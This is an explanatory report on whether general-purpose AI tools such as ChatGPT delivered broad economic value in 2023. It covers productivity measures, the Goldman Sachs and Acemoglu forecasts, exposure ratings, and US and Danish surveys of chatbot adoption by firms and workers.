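# Economic and productivity evidence on general-purpose AI tools in 2023

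## What would count as broad value, and how is it measured?

General-purpose AI tools are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that handle many kinds of task from written instructions. They belong to generative AI, the wider class of systems that produce text, code, images or other content. In 2023 they reached a mass public, and banks, consultancies and software vendors predicted large economic gains across most industries. Whether those gains arrived that year depends partly on what counts as a gain. Evidence that a clerk drafts letters faster is only weak evidence that a country produces more per hour of work.

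### The tools a worker could use in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free preview on November 30, 2022, using a model from the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI (2022) warned that it sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, and that rewording a question could determine whether it answered at all. GPT-4 followed on March 14, 2023, at first only in limited capacity for paying subscribers, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases major new chatbot engine* (2023). Two people who both said they used ChatGPT could therefore have been using quite different tools. In tests for OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 solved 67 percent of a set of Python coding problems against 48 percent for GPT-3.5, and human raters preferred its answer on 70 percent of prompts. But the two models got the same mark on the writing part of a graduate admissions exam, and GPT-4 still invented facts. Its best-known result,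 a bar exam score in the top tenth of test takers, looks weaker now because *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of July test takers and the 45th of qualified attorneys.

Office versions of these tools arrived late in the year. OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Enterprise, with unlimited GPT-4, on August 28. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that summarizes email threads in Outlook, rewrites paragraphs in Word and adds formula columns in Excel, went on general sale on November 1 at $30 per user per month, as Microsoft (2023) had announced in September. Only large customers could buy it, with a minimum purchase of 300 seats, or $9,000 a month. Microsoft announced the end of that minimum in January 2024 in *Bringing the full power of Copilot to more people and businesses*. Most of any economic effect in 2023 must therefore have come from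 chatbots that workers chose to use on their own, and from specialized products such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

### Productivity, and a clerk with a spare half hour

Economists judge a technology mainly by productivity. The handbook of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* gives the two standard measures. Labor productivity is output per hour:

$$\text{labor productivity} = \frac{\text{real output}}{\text{hours worked}}$$

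"Real" means that statisticians have removed the effect of price changes. Total factor productivity (TFP) divides the same output by labor and capital together:

$$\text{TFP} = \frac{\text{real output}}{\text{combined input of labor and capital}}$$

In the combined input, an item that takes up more of total costs (Bureau of Labor Statistics) gets more weight. In growth rates, with $Q$ for output, $K$ for capital, $L$ for labor and $w$ for the cost shares, which add up to one, the formula becomes:

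$$\frac{\Delta \text{TFP}}{\text{TFP}} \approx \frac{\Delta Q}{Q} - w_K\frac{\Delta K}{K} - w_L\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

Suppose output grows 3 percent, hours 1 percent and capital 4 percent, and capital makes up 40 percent of costs and labor the other 60 percent. Labor productivity rises by about 2 percent, while total factor productivity (TFP) rises by 3 − 1.6 − 0.6 = 0.8 percent. The other 1.2 points of labor productivity growth come from giving each worker more equipment. The distinction matters for AI because a company can raise its output per hour by buying more computers, which alone would leave TFP unchanged. Better management and economies of scale also raise TFP, so it doesn't measure technology alone.

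If a clerk needs 40 minutes to write a report and 30 with a chatbot, the chatbot saves a quarter of the time and raises output on that task by a third, from 1.5 reports an hour to 2. Both figures describe the same change, so it helps to check which one a study reports.

The clerk spends only two hours of a 40-hour week on reports and writes three. With the chatbot, those three take an hour and a half, so output per hour on reports rises by a third. If the clerk spends the spare half hour on other work at the usual pace, the week produces what used to take 40.5 hours, and labor productivity over the whole week rises by only 1.25 percent. If the clerk instead uses the half hour to write a fourth report, and someone needs it, the gain is about 1.7 percent.

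Economists make a similar calculation for whole countries. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, use Hulten's theorem, which says that the overall productivity gain is, to a first approximation, the share of the economy affected times the average productivity impact there. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the fraction of tasks affected by the average cost saving on those tasks. For the clerk, that is 5 percent of the week times a 25 percent saving, or 1.25 percent again.

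### Why a gain at one level need not reach the next

The calculation assumed that the clerk works through the spare half hour. Pass-through is the share of time savings that becomes extra output instead of rest, rework or unrecorded improvements in quality. At a pass-through of one half, the clerk's 1.25 percent gain falls to about 0.6 percent. At zero, no gain appears in the statistics, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts coffee breaks as hours worked.

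*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations. Of those who used chatbots, 85 percent said they moved saved time to other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent said they took extra breaks or leisure. About 30 percent said they spent more time on the same tasks where they had saved it. (Workers could give more than one answer.) These answers make a pass-through of zero unlikely, but they don't show how large it is, since the "other task" might be checking what the chatbot wrote. Economists also use "pass-through" for the effect of productivity on wages, which is a separate, later step.

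Value can appear at six levels: the task, the worker, the firm, the industry, the economy and the consumer. A worker's gains may not reach the firm, most often because the work has to wait for something else. If every report sits in a manager's inbox for two days, customers won't notice that drafting each one took ten minutes less. The firm must also pay for licenses, training and checking. If it has no use for more output, it gains only by cutting hours or hiring less, which takes time and may never happen.

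A firm can gain from AI without its industry gaining. Better advertising copy, for example, may win customers from a rival that sells an identical product, so the firm's extra revenue is the rival's loss. AI use can also burden people outside the firm. In the Danish survey, 10 percent of the teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their pupils' use of it. This extra work offset part of the time the pupils saved.

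A large gain in a small industry barely changes productivity across the whole economy. Gains in government, nonprofit institutions and households don't count toward the headline US productivity figures at all. Statisticians leave these sectors out because they estimate output there mainly from what the workers cost, a method that implies little or no productivity growth however efficiently people work. A US public school teacher who prepares lessons in half the time, for example, doesn't raise the headline figure. Businesses, which the figure does cover, made up about 77 percent of GDP in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

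Consumers can gain even when no company records a sale. For example, someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a lease receives a form of consumer surplus.

A good year for national productivity is not in itself evidence that AI helped, because output per hour reflects investment, management, the use of spare capacity and workers' effort as well as technology.

### What "broad" means

Much of the optimism of 2023 rested on the idea that AI is a general-purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, used the term for technologies such as the steam engine and the electric motor, which many industries use, which keep improving, and which make research and development in those industries more productive. A pocket knife does many jobs but has not led to a wave of inventions, so it is a general-purpose tool but not a general-purpose technology.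 Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have all three traits. They may well be right, but even a technology as important as electricity can add almost nothing to output in its first year, because firms have to invent new procedures around it before they get the full benefit. The productivity J-curve is one account of how that delay appears in productivity figures.

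Value from AI tools in 2023 was broad if it passes these tests:

- Workers used the tools across many industries, and used them for work.
- Many kinds of worker gained, in different occupations and at different levels of skill and experience.
- The effect is visible outside a few sectors, in something other than use itself, such as output, pay, company results or prices.

Wide use is the easiest of these to show and to oversell. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023) reported that teams in over 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies, the largest US firms by revenue, had adopted ChatGPT. According to a footnote, the figure counts companies with registered accounts on their email domains, so one employee's account was enough for a company to be included. The figure therefore doesn't show whether these companies gained a great deal from ChatGPT or almost nothing.

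### How researchers look for an effect

Before anyone had data on results, researchers estimated AI exposure, meaning how many of a job's tasks AI could speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had human annotators and GPT-4 rate tasks from a US government database of 1,016 occupations. By the human ratings, 3 percent of US workers had over half their tasks exposed to the language and code abilities that existed at the time, but the figure rose to as much as 49 percent when the researchers also counted other generative models and software not yet built. Definitions also differ between studies. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, whereas Eloundou and colleagues ask whether AI would save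 a person time, regardless of whether it assists or replaces them. Exposure can help researchers decide where to look for value, but it doesn't meet any of the tests above, and Eloundou and colleagues caution that technical feasibility does not guarantee higher productivity.

In a randomized experiment, researchers give a tool to people chosen by chance and compare them with people who did not get it. Random choice makes the groups alike on average, in ambition as well as age, so any later difference comes from the tool or from luck. No other method is as good at showing that a tool caused a gain, but the results may not extend to other jobs and workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of the Danish study, point out that the experiments concentrated on occupations where the gains are largest, and that many workers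 lack the favorable conditions of an experiment. Where a company introduces a tool in phases, researchers can compare early and late recipients instead, as Brynjolfsson, Li and a colleague did for customer support agents. Such a comparison comes close to an experiment if the order of the phases was unrelated to which workers were about to improve anyway.

Access to the tool is usually not random, and keen, able or younger workers start using it first. Difference-in-differences partly corrects for this by comparing changes instead of levels. If users' pay rose 5 percent after ChatGPT appeared and non-users' pay rose 4 percent, the estimated effect is one percentage point, however much more the users earned to begin with. The method assumes that without chatbots the pay of both groups would have grown at the same rate. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the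 groups moved together before November 2022, as Humlum and Vestergaard do. Even then, the comparison would show no effect if chatbots raised or lowered everyone's pay equally.

Each such estimate comes with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. Researchers build a 95 percent interval by a procedure that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repeated samples. An estimate of zero with an interval from −20 to +20 percent is compatible with a large loss, a large gain or no effect. The Danish estimates for earnings also center on zero, but their intervals are narrow enough to exclude average effects above 2 percent. They do not rule out smaller effects. If the clerk's employer had paid out the whole 1.25 percent as a raise, that raise would still fit inside the interval.

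### Judging 2023 from later years

Much of the best evidence on 2023 appeared long afterwards. Linking surveys to payroll records takes years, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics was still revising its 2023 productivity figure in November 2026. Late publication is therefore not a flaw, as long as the data describe 2023.

Evidence about 2023 must also come from tools that were available that year. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the successive models, lists the limits that OpenAI reported for GPT-4: it invented facts, took in only a short stretch of text at a time and did not learn from experience after release. A large gain found in an experiment with a 2025 model can't be credited to 2023, because office workers did not have that model then. The Danish surveys show how easy it is to mix up evidence from different years. The first round, in late 2023, asked about ChatGPT. The second,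 a year later, covered all chatbots, including companies' custom versions, and by then far more employers encouraged their use.

A later finding of little or no effect is some evidence about 2023. If pay had changed by no more than 2 percent after two years, with better tools and employers more willing to use them, a large effect on pay within the first year is hard to believe.

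## What economic gains were predicted in 2023, and how were the figures calculated?

In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, dated March 26, 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could eventually raise world GDP by 7 percent. A year later, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US total factor productivity by less than 1 percent over ten years. Both estimates are ultimately based on the same US government database of jobs and tasks, and they differ mainly in how much of that work AI would change. They provide little evidence about AI's economic effects in 2023.

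### Tasks that a chatbot could halve

Eloundou and colleagues produced the best-known exposure ratings of 2023, which Acemoglu later built on. The ratings count a task as exposed if access to a language model would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half, without the recipient noticing or caring that a model had helped. A task is directly exposed if ChatGPT alone could meet this standard, and indirectly exposed if someone would first have to build further software around the model.

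About 15 percent of the 19,265 tasks were rated as directly exposed. Including indirectly exposed tasks raised the share to 47 percent in the human ratings and 56 percent in GPT-4's.

The study's most prominent result is that around 80 percent of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19 percent at least half. Both figures use a middle measure, which counts an indirectly exposed task as half a task. The 80 percent therefore includes workers with no tasks that ChatGPT could speed up enough to count as exposed, if new software might one day do so for a fifth of their tasks.

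Exposure was higher in better-paid jobs. No workers in the jobs that need the least preparation had more than half their tasks exposed on this measure, compared with about a third of workers in the second highest of five preparation groups. Writing and programming jobs scored high, while manufacturing, farming and mining scored low. If the ratings were right, office workers would feel the effects first.

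The ratings are a reasonable guide to which occupations AI might affect, but a poor guide to whether it might affect a particular task. The researchers did part of the labeling themselves and gave the rest to people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. These raters knew the models well but mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. GPT-4 and the humans agreed on direct exposure about 81 percent of the time. However, each marked only about 15 percent of tasks as exposed, so two raters picking tasks at random at that rate would agree about 75 percent of the time. GPT-4 and the humans agreed much more closely on whole occupations, with indirect exposure included.

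Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when any of this would happen. They guessed that real time savings would be smaller than their estimates, which is one reason they set the threshold for time saved as high as one half.

### From exposed jobs to 7 percent of world GDP

Hatzius and colleagues estimated exposure themselves. The government database sorts work into 39 kinds of activity, and they judged that AI could take over 13 of them, such as scheduling, keeping records and analyzing data. They assumed that AI could handle these up to level 4 on a seven-point difficulty scale. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is level 4, and analyzing the cost of medical care at all US hospitals is level 6. They ruled out automation in jobs that people do largely outdoors or with their hands.

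On these assumptions, two-thirds of US occupations are exposed to some degree, and in most of those AI could do between a quarter and a half of the work. When occupations are weighted by employment, AI could do a quarter of all US work. The share is 46 percent in office and administrative support, 44 percent in legal jobs and 6 percent in construction. Worldwide it is 18 percent, the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs. That figure adds up the exposed parts of many jobs, so it is not a forecast that 300 million people will lose theirs. In an illustrative scenario for the United States, AI replaces 7 percent of workers, assists 63 percent and leaves 30 percent unaffected.

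The next step turns exposure into productivity, and it has three parts:

- Companies save the labor of the 7 percent whom AI replaces.
- Most of those workers find new jobs, in which they are slightly less productive than before.
- The workers who stay in partly exposed jobs produce more.

Together these add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for ten years, roughly doubling its recent pace.

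Most of the 1.5-point boost comes from the workers who stay. When Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI replaces nobody, the boost fell only to 1.2 points. They based the size of these workers' gains on five studies of firms that had adopted AI, in which worker productivity grew faster by between 1.7 and 6.8 points a year, with a median of 2.6. Coupé and Wu (2025) point out in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* that these studies, which date from 2019 to 2022, measured the effect of AI that was not generative. Firms that adopt a technology early are also likely to be those with the most to gain from it. The 1.5 points therefore rest largely on the assumption that generative AI would do for well over half of all workers what older AI had done for a few early adopters. Hatzius and colleagues acknowledge that the studies' results are hard to extrapolate.

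The bank's own alternative scenarios differ by a factor of almost ten:

| Scenario | Added US labor productivity growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| AI can do only much easier tasks (level 2) | 0.3 |
| Gains take 30 years instead of 10 | 0.5 |
| Gains take 20 years | 0.7 |
| AI replaces no workers | 1.2 |
| Baseline | 1.5 |
| AI replaces many more workers | 2.4 |
| AI can do much harder tasks (level 6) | 2.9 |

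The predicted gain depends most on how difficult a task AI can do. If AI can only do tasks up to difficulty level 2, it can skim a short article for its main point but not work out the financing of a building, and the gain falls by four-fifths.

Hatzius and colleagues estimated that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 1.4 percentage points across the countries Goldman Sachs covers, and from this they derived the 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion, gain in world output. The 7 percent is the total rise in yearly output after a decade, not 7 percent growth every year. But 1.4 points a year compounds to about 15 percent over ten years, roughly twice the published figure, and they did not explain the difference. A later Goldman Sachs article gives 15 percent as the most that AI could add to world GDP in the long run, with two reasons to expect less. The bank's forecasts already allowed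 for some innovation, so adding the whole AI gain would count part of it twice. Underlying productivity growth also tends to slow as countries develop.

The consultancy McKinsey published a higher forecast in 2023. According to Acemoglu, it predicted that AI and other automation technologies together would raise annual GDP growth in advanced economies by up to 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points over the coming decade. This range isn't directly comparable to Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points because it includes automation unrelated to chatbots.

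### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu asked what the experiments available at the time would imply for the whole US economy. His formula, the share of the economy affected times the average cost saving there, needs two numbers, and he built each from two others. In the published version they are:

$$\text{share of GDP affected} = 0.20 \times 0.23 = 0.046$$

$$\text{average cost saving} = 0.27 \times 0.535 = 0.144$$

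$$\text{TFP gain over ten years} = 0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

The 0.20 is the share of US work exposed to AI. Acemoglu took GPT-4's ratings from the exposure study, kept only tasks of which AI could do more than half, and weighted occupations by their total wages. The 0.23 is the share of exposed tasks that companies could profitably hand to AI within ten years. Acemoglu took it from research by Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision (software that interprets images) and applied it to every kind of task. The 0.27 is the labor saving on an affected task, the average of 40 percent in a writing experiment with ChatGPT and 14 percent in a study of customer support agents.

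The last factor, 0.535, is labor's share of costs in the industries that do the exposed work. If wages make up about half the cost of a task, saving 27 percent of the labor lowers the total cost by about 14 percent. Coupé and Wu, who cite an earlier version in which the number was 0.57, call it the share of jobs exposed to generative AI. That can't be right, because the 0.20 already covers exposure and the formula would then count it twice. The published paper also gives the average labor share, before any adjustment for exposure, as 0.576, which is very close to the older number. Using 0.57 instead of 0.535 raises the result from 0.66 percent to 0.71 percent, which explains why Acemoglu's April 2024 draft had a slightly higher figure.

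A gain in TFP usually leads companies to invest more, which adds to output. If the capital stock grows in proportion, the 0.66 percent TFP gain raises GDP by 1.16 percent over the decade.

Acemoglu considered even this too high, because the experiments had tested AI on tasks that are easy for it to learn, such as drafting, transcribing and classifying, which have a fairly clear measure of success. Harder tasks, such as diagnosing, advising and hiring, depend on context and often lack such a measure. He classified about 27 percent of the exposed work as hard. Nobody had measured how much labor AI saves on hard tasks, so he assumed 7 percent, half the figure for customer support. This lowers the TFP gain to 0.53 percent. He described these inputs as speculative.

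### Why the two results are so far apart

Over ten years, the 1.5 points a year in the Goldman Sachs baseline compound to a gain of about 16 percent in US labor productivity, while Acemoglu's GDP gain is about 1 percent. The two sides largely agree on how much AI helps the people who use it. A worker whose productivity grows by an extra 2.6 points a year, the median in the bank's five studies, ends the decade about 29 percent more productive. Acemoglu's labor saving of 27 percent implies a gain that is, if anything, larger, at 37 percent more output per hour on the task.

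The estimates differ in how widely they apply the productivity gain. Hatzius and colleagues applied it to all the work of everyone in a job partly exposed to AI, while Acemoglu applied it to 4.6 percent of the economy.

That makes the 0.23 the most important number in his calculation, and the weakest. The profitable share could well be higher for text than for images, because an office worker needs only a subscription, while a factory that wants cameras to inspect its parts may have to pay for a system of its own. Acemoglu conceded that the step was "not an innocuous" one and that he had no other source. Raising the share to 30 percent, as in a scenario where the cost of computer vision falls quickly, lifts his TFP estimate to about 0.9 percent. If companies could profitably use AI for every exposed task, the estimate would be 2.9 percent, with a GDP gain of about 5 percent. That is not far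 below the 7 percent that Goldman Sachs predicted for the world, but well short of the bank's productivity figure for the United States.

Coupé and Wu reasonably object that Acemoglu bases his 27 percent labor saving on an average of only two studies. They combined more than 1,000 estimates from 45 studies and found that generative AI raises productivity on a task by about 17 percent on average. Using their average instead lowers Acemoglu's estimated TFP gain to about 0.4 percent. Adding a third experiment to his original two, in which programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a task 56 percent faster, raises the gain to 0.89 percent. Both results are far below the bank's baseline.

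A more serious criticism is that the formula omits several possible gains. Acemoglu counted the tasks that AI takes over and those in which it assists people, but not improvements in work that machines already do, such as automated computer security. He discussed new kinds of work that AI might create, including better ways of organizing a business, but did not add any productivity from them to his estimate. He also left out faster scientific research because he thought large advances of that sort were unlikely within ten years. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that these are the most important ways AI could raise productivity, and that a paper about AI's whole economic effect can't dismiss them in a sentence. It also argues that a shift to heavy computing in more fields of research could alone double the rate of productivity growth.

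The formula multiplies existing tasks by savings that researchers measured with early tools, so it leaves out gains from later improvements to the tools and from inventions that follow from them. This is a strong criticism of the 0.66 percent figure as a ten-year forecast. The figure is better read as an estimate of how much the AI available in 2023 could improve the work done that year, once companies had adopted it wherever it was profitable, and this narrower scope makes it useful for assessing 2023.

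Acemoglu called his estimate of 0.66 percent a likely upper bound because it also left out factors that would lower it. Fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and the formula omits the cost of reorganizing a company around a new technology. But the label is hard to defend because the formula also excludes research and new kinds of work, which could raise the estimate. He added that some new activities, such as deepfakes and manipulative advertising, could raise GDP while making people worse off.

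### What the forecasts said about 2023

Hatzius and colleagues described a decade of faster growth that would start only when about half of businesses had adopted generative AI. They noted that the productivity booms from the electric motor and the personal computer began about 20 years after each invention. They considered the timing so uncertain that they left Goldman Sachs' regular economic forecasts unchanged. *Artificial intelligence*, a summary on the bank's website, gives the gains of 7 percent and 1.5 points "over a 10-year period" but doesn't state when the period begins, so a reader in 2023 could easily have assumed that it had already begun.

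In a 2024 interview with Goldman Sachs, Joseph Briggs, one of the report's two main authors, said that AI had not had much impact on productivity so far. Briggs attributed this to low adoption, with about 5 percent of companies reporting that they used generative AI in regular production. The forecast for the decade had not changed, because it assumed no boost from AI before 2027.

The Goldman Sachs article with the 15 percent figure also predicts that AI will first have a measurable effect on US GDP in 2027, and later in other economies. It expects AI to add 0.4 percentage points to US growth by 2034, about a quarter of the widely quoted 1.5. The article still gives 1.5 as the gain from widespread adoption over ten years, before the bank allows for double counting and the slowing trend. The 0.4 figure better reflects what the bank's economists expected to see in the statistics.

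Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent also covers a decade. Spread evenly, that is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, far too little to detect in one year's productivity figures. Flat productivity in 2023 would therefore fit his forecast and Goldman Sachs's equally well. A visible jump that year would have been surprising under either forecast, because it would have been larger than Acemoglu's estimate implies and four years earlier than Goldman Sachs expected.

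## Which industries and workers used chatbots in 2023, and for what?

Something like 15 percent of Danish workers were using ChatGPT for their jobs around the end of 2023, most of them probably for only a few of their tasks. In a Danish survey that began that November, about half of workers said they had used ChatGPT, but the survey covered only 11 occupations. In September, 3.7 percent of US businesses reported using AI of any kind, which doesn't show how many workers used chatbots. Goldman Sachs expected faster growth only once about half of businesses had adopted generative AI.

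### What US businesses reported

The best figures on firms come from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million employers into six panels and contacts a different panel every two weeks. About 16 percent respond, and the Bureau weights their answers to represent businesses of every size, sector and state. In September 2023 it began asking whether each business had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks.

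The share that answered yes rose from 3.7 percent in September to 5.4 percent in February 2024, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*. These firms were larger than average, and the share of all employees who worked for them rose from about 4.5 to nearly 9 percent. Averages for December to February, when the Bureau asked some extra questions about AI, show how uneven use was:

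| Businesses | Share using AI, percent |
|---|---|
| All | 5.0 |
| Information sector | 18.1 |
| Educational services | 9.1 |
| Finance and insurance | 6.9 |
| Construction | 1.4 |
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | 1.4 |
| 1–4 employees | 5.5 |
| 100–249 employees | 4.8 |
| 250 or more employees | 7.2 |

The information sector includes software producers, publishers, film companies and web hosts. Professional, scientific and technical firms were also more likely than most to use AI. In the fall, 9.1 percent of them did, compared with 1.2 percent of hotels and restaurants, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023). This is roughly the pattern expected from the exposure ratings.

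The Census Bureau's figures cover far more than chatbots. The Bureau gave machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples of AI, so a warehouse that forecast demand with ten-year-old software could correctly answer yes. In an earlier Census survey, 3.2 percent of businesses had used AI between 2016 and 2018, excluding firms that didn't know whether they used it. The comparable figure for February 2024 is 6.0 percent. Use had nearly doubled, but as much as half of the 2024 total may have been unrelated to ChatGPT.

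The extra questions included a checklist of 17 kinds of AI. Among firms that had used any in the previous six months, 28 percent ticked marketing automation, 22 percent virtual agents or chatbots, 19 percent natural language processing, and 17 percent each text analytics and data analytics. Only 11 percent ticked large language models, which is 1 percent of all businesses. That surely understates the use of ChatGPT, because a shop owner who writes advertisements with it might tick marketing automation without having heard of large language models. Older kinds of AI were clearly more common among big employers. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the AI-using firms by employment, data analytics rose to 33 percent and robotics process automation was at 30 percent, while large language models fell to 3 percent.

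The best evidence of chatbot use in the BTOS is indirect. In the earlier survey, the larger a firm was, the more likely it was to use AI. By the winter of 2023–24, firms with one to four employees were more likely to use it than firms with five to 99. The youngest firms also used AI at a higher rate than the oldest, 7.1 percent compared with 2.8 percent. Bonney and colleagues suggest that generative AI may be the reason, because it costs little and helps a few people do many different jobs.

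Most businesses saw no use for AI. Among firms that did not expect to use it in the next six months, 81 percent said it was not applicable to their business. Only 7 percent said they did not know enough about what AI could do, 7 percent cited privacy or security, and 4 percent cited cost. Bonney and colleagues give barber shops, nail salons and dry cleaners as examples of businesses that may not yet see a use for AI. They also suspect that some owners who ticked "not applicable" didn't know what the tools could do. A dry cleaner, for example, could use ChatGPT to help answer complaints and write job advertisements.

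Less than 1 percent of these firms said they were not using AI because it had failed to meet their expectations. But about one in seven firms using AI did not expect to be using it six months later, so some of the use in 2023 was probably a trial. Half of the firms using AI had changed nothing to use it, while 21 percent had trained staff and 20 percent had developed new workflows.

### Half the workers in eleven Danish occupations

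The most detailed evidence from the time on workers' chatbot use is the survey by Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*. They and Statistics Denmark invited 100,000 people to take part between November 2023 and January 2024. They chose 11 occupations in which ChatGPT could halve the time for at least one task: accountants, customer support specialists, financial advisors, human resources staff, IT support specialists, journalists, legal professionals, marketing professionals, office clerks, software developers and teachers.

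The response rate was 29 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard had about 18,000 workers after dropping people who had changed occupation or had not finished the questionnaire. A low response rate could bias the results if people who liked ChatGPT were more likely to respond. To check, the researchers offered some randomly chosen people a larger prize for taking part. This drew more respondents, but their answers did not differ systematically from those of the others, which suggests that enthusiasm had little effect on who responded.

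Almost everyone had heard of ChatGPT. How many had used it depends on what counts as use:

| Use of ChatGPT in the 11 occupations, percent of workers | Ever | In the past two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| For any purpose | Over 50 | 32 |
| For work | 40 | 27 |
| For a core task of the job | 24 | 18 |

The widely quoted "half of workers" is the largest figure in this table, about three times the share who had recently used ChatGPT for something central to their job.

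Software developers were the most likely to have ever used ChatGPT, at 79 percent, with marketing professionals close behind. Financial advisors were the least likely, at 34 percent, and office clerks were only slightly higher. Men and younger workers used it more. Just 6 percent of workers had a paid subscription, so most of this use involved the free version, based on GPT-3.5.

Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers about six typical tasks in each occupation. For any one task, only about one worker in ten had used ChatGPT, and the rate was nearly the same for important and minor tasks.

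Workers who thought ChatGPT could save them time but did not plan to use it mostly blamed restrictions on its use or a need for training. Few worried about becoming dependent on it or losing their jobs. The survey also included a randomized experiment that showed some workers which of their tasks experts thought ChatGPT could speed up. These workers' own estimates moved about 15 percent closer to the experts' and stayed there, but two weeks later they were no more likely than the other workers to have used ChatGPT. Lack of information was apparently not the main obstacle in these jobs, although two weeks is a short time to change how one works.

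### How 4 percent and 50 percent can both be true

The two surveys' results are much closer when the Danish figure covers all jobs and counts only recent use for work. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated use in occupations they did not survey by assuming that it rises in proportion to exposure. On that assumption, 31 percent of all Danish workers had ever used ChatGPT and 22 percent had used it for work. In the surveyed occupations, about two-thirds of those who had used it for work had done so in the past two weeks. If the same was true in other occupations, around 15 percent of all Danish workers had used ChatGPT for work in the past two weeks.

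Surveys of whole populations give similar results. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke 2026) reports that 15 percent of UK workers used AI software at work in the third quarter of 2023, and 24 percent in the second quarter of 2024. The paper's own data come from face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, most of them in the first half of 2024. Across these countries, 12 percent of workers used generative AI for their job, and national shares ranged from under 3 percent to about a quarter.

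According to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), the Pew Research Center found in February 2024 that 27 percent of US adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT, for work or otherwise. Pew samples from postal addresses and includes people without internet access, so it does not overcount people who spend a lot of time online.

Part of the gap between roughly 15 percent of workers and 5 percent of firms arises because the firm figure counts each firm equally, while most firms are tiny and most people work for large ones. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve, reports that US firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of all firms but employ 56 percent of workers.

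A hypothetical small economy with similar proportions has 100 firms and 1,000 workers. One firm builds tractors and employs 505 people, and each of the other 99 employs five. Two hundred of the workers have office jobs that suit a chatbot, half of them at the tractor company. Four of the small firms are marketing agencies whose 20 employees all use ChatGPT to draft the copy they sell. Another 80 office workers, 50 at the tractor company and 30 at other small firms, have used it to tidy up emails or out of curiosity. Nobody else has tried it.

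If a statistician asks each firm whether it uses AI in producing goods or services, the four agencies say yes. The tractor company truthfully says no, because it doesn't sell emails. The results are:

- 4 percent of firms use AI (4 of 100).
- 10 percent of all workers have used ChatGPT (100 of 1,000).
- 50 percent of office workers have used it (100 of 200).

If the tractor company puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions, it then reports that it uses AI. The share of firms using AI rises only from 4 to 5 percent, but the share of employees who work at such a firm rises from 2 to 52.5 percent, even though no more workers are using AI.

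As Allen points out, a figure weighted by employment should normally be higher than the share of workers who use AI, because it counts everyone at a firm that uses AI. In the winter of 2023–24, it seems to have been lower. Firms that reported AI use in the BTOS employed only about 7 percent of workers, half the rough Danish estimate, even though Humlum and Vestergaard judge that use of ChatGPT was similar in Denmark and the United States. Firm size therefore can't explain the rest of the gap, which has at least three other likely causes.

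The first is the wording of the question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that asking about "producing goods or services" leaves out simple tasks such as drafting emails. The checklist in the extra questions used the same phrase but covered six months instead of two weeks and gave many more examples of AI. With these changes, the share of firms reporting AI rose from 5.0 to 8.8 percent, and the share of employees working at those firms rose from about 7 to 20 percent.

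Allen cites early workplace surveys showing considerable chatbot use without the knowledge or approval of managers or IT departments. Managers who did know may have been reluctant to report it while companies were still worried about how the tools might affect security.

About 11 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that they did not know whether they used AI. These tended to be large firms, and together they employed 23 percent of workers. The person who fills in the form at a large company, often someone in accounting, may not know whether the marketing department uses AI.

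The BTOS is a reasonable measure of how many businesses had deliberately made AI part of what they sold, but a poor measure of how many people used chatbots at work.

### Writing first, then everything else

Far more is known about who used ChatGPT in 2023 than about what they typed into it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and several universities, is the largest study of message content. It traces the growth of the consumer version from its launch to July 2025, when about 10 percent of the world's adults used it. However, the 1.1 million messages analyzed for content date only from June 2024 onward, according to *More Personal, Less Professional*, an article about the study in the newsletter AI Humanist. The study is therefore not direct evidence of what people did with ChatGPT in 2023.

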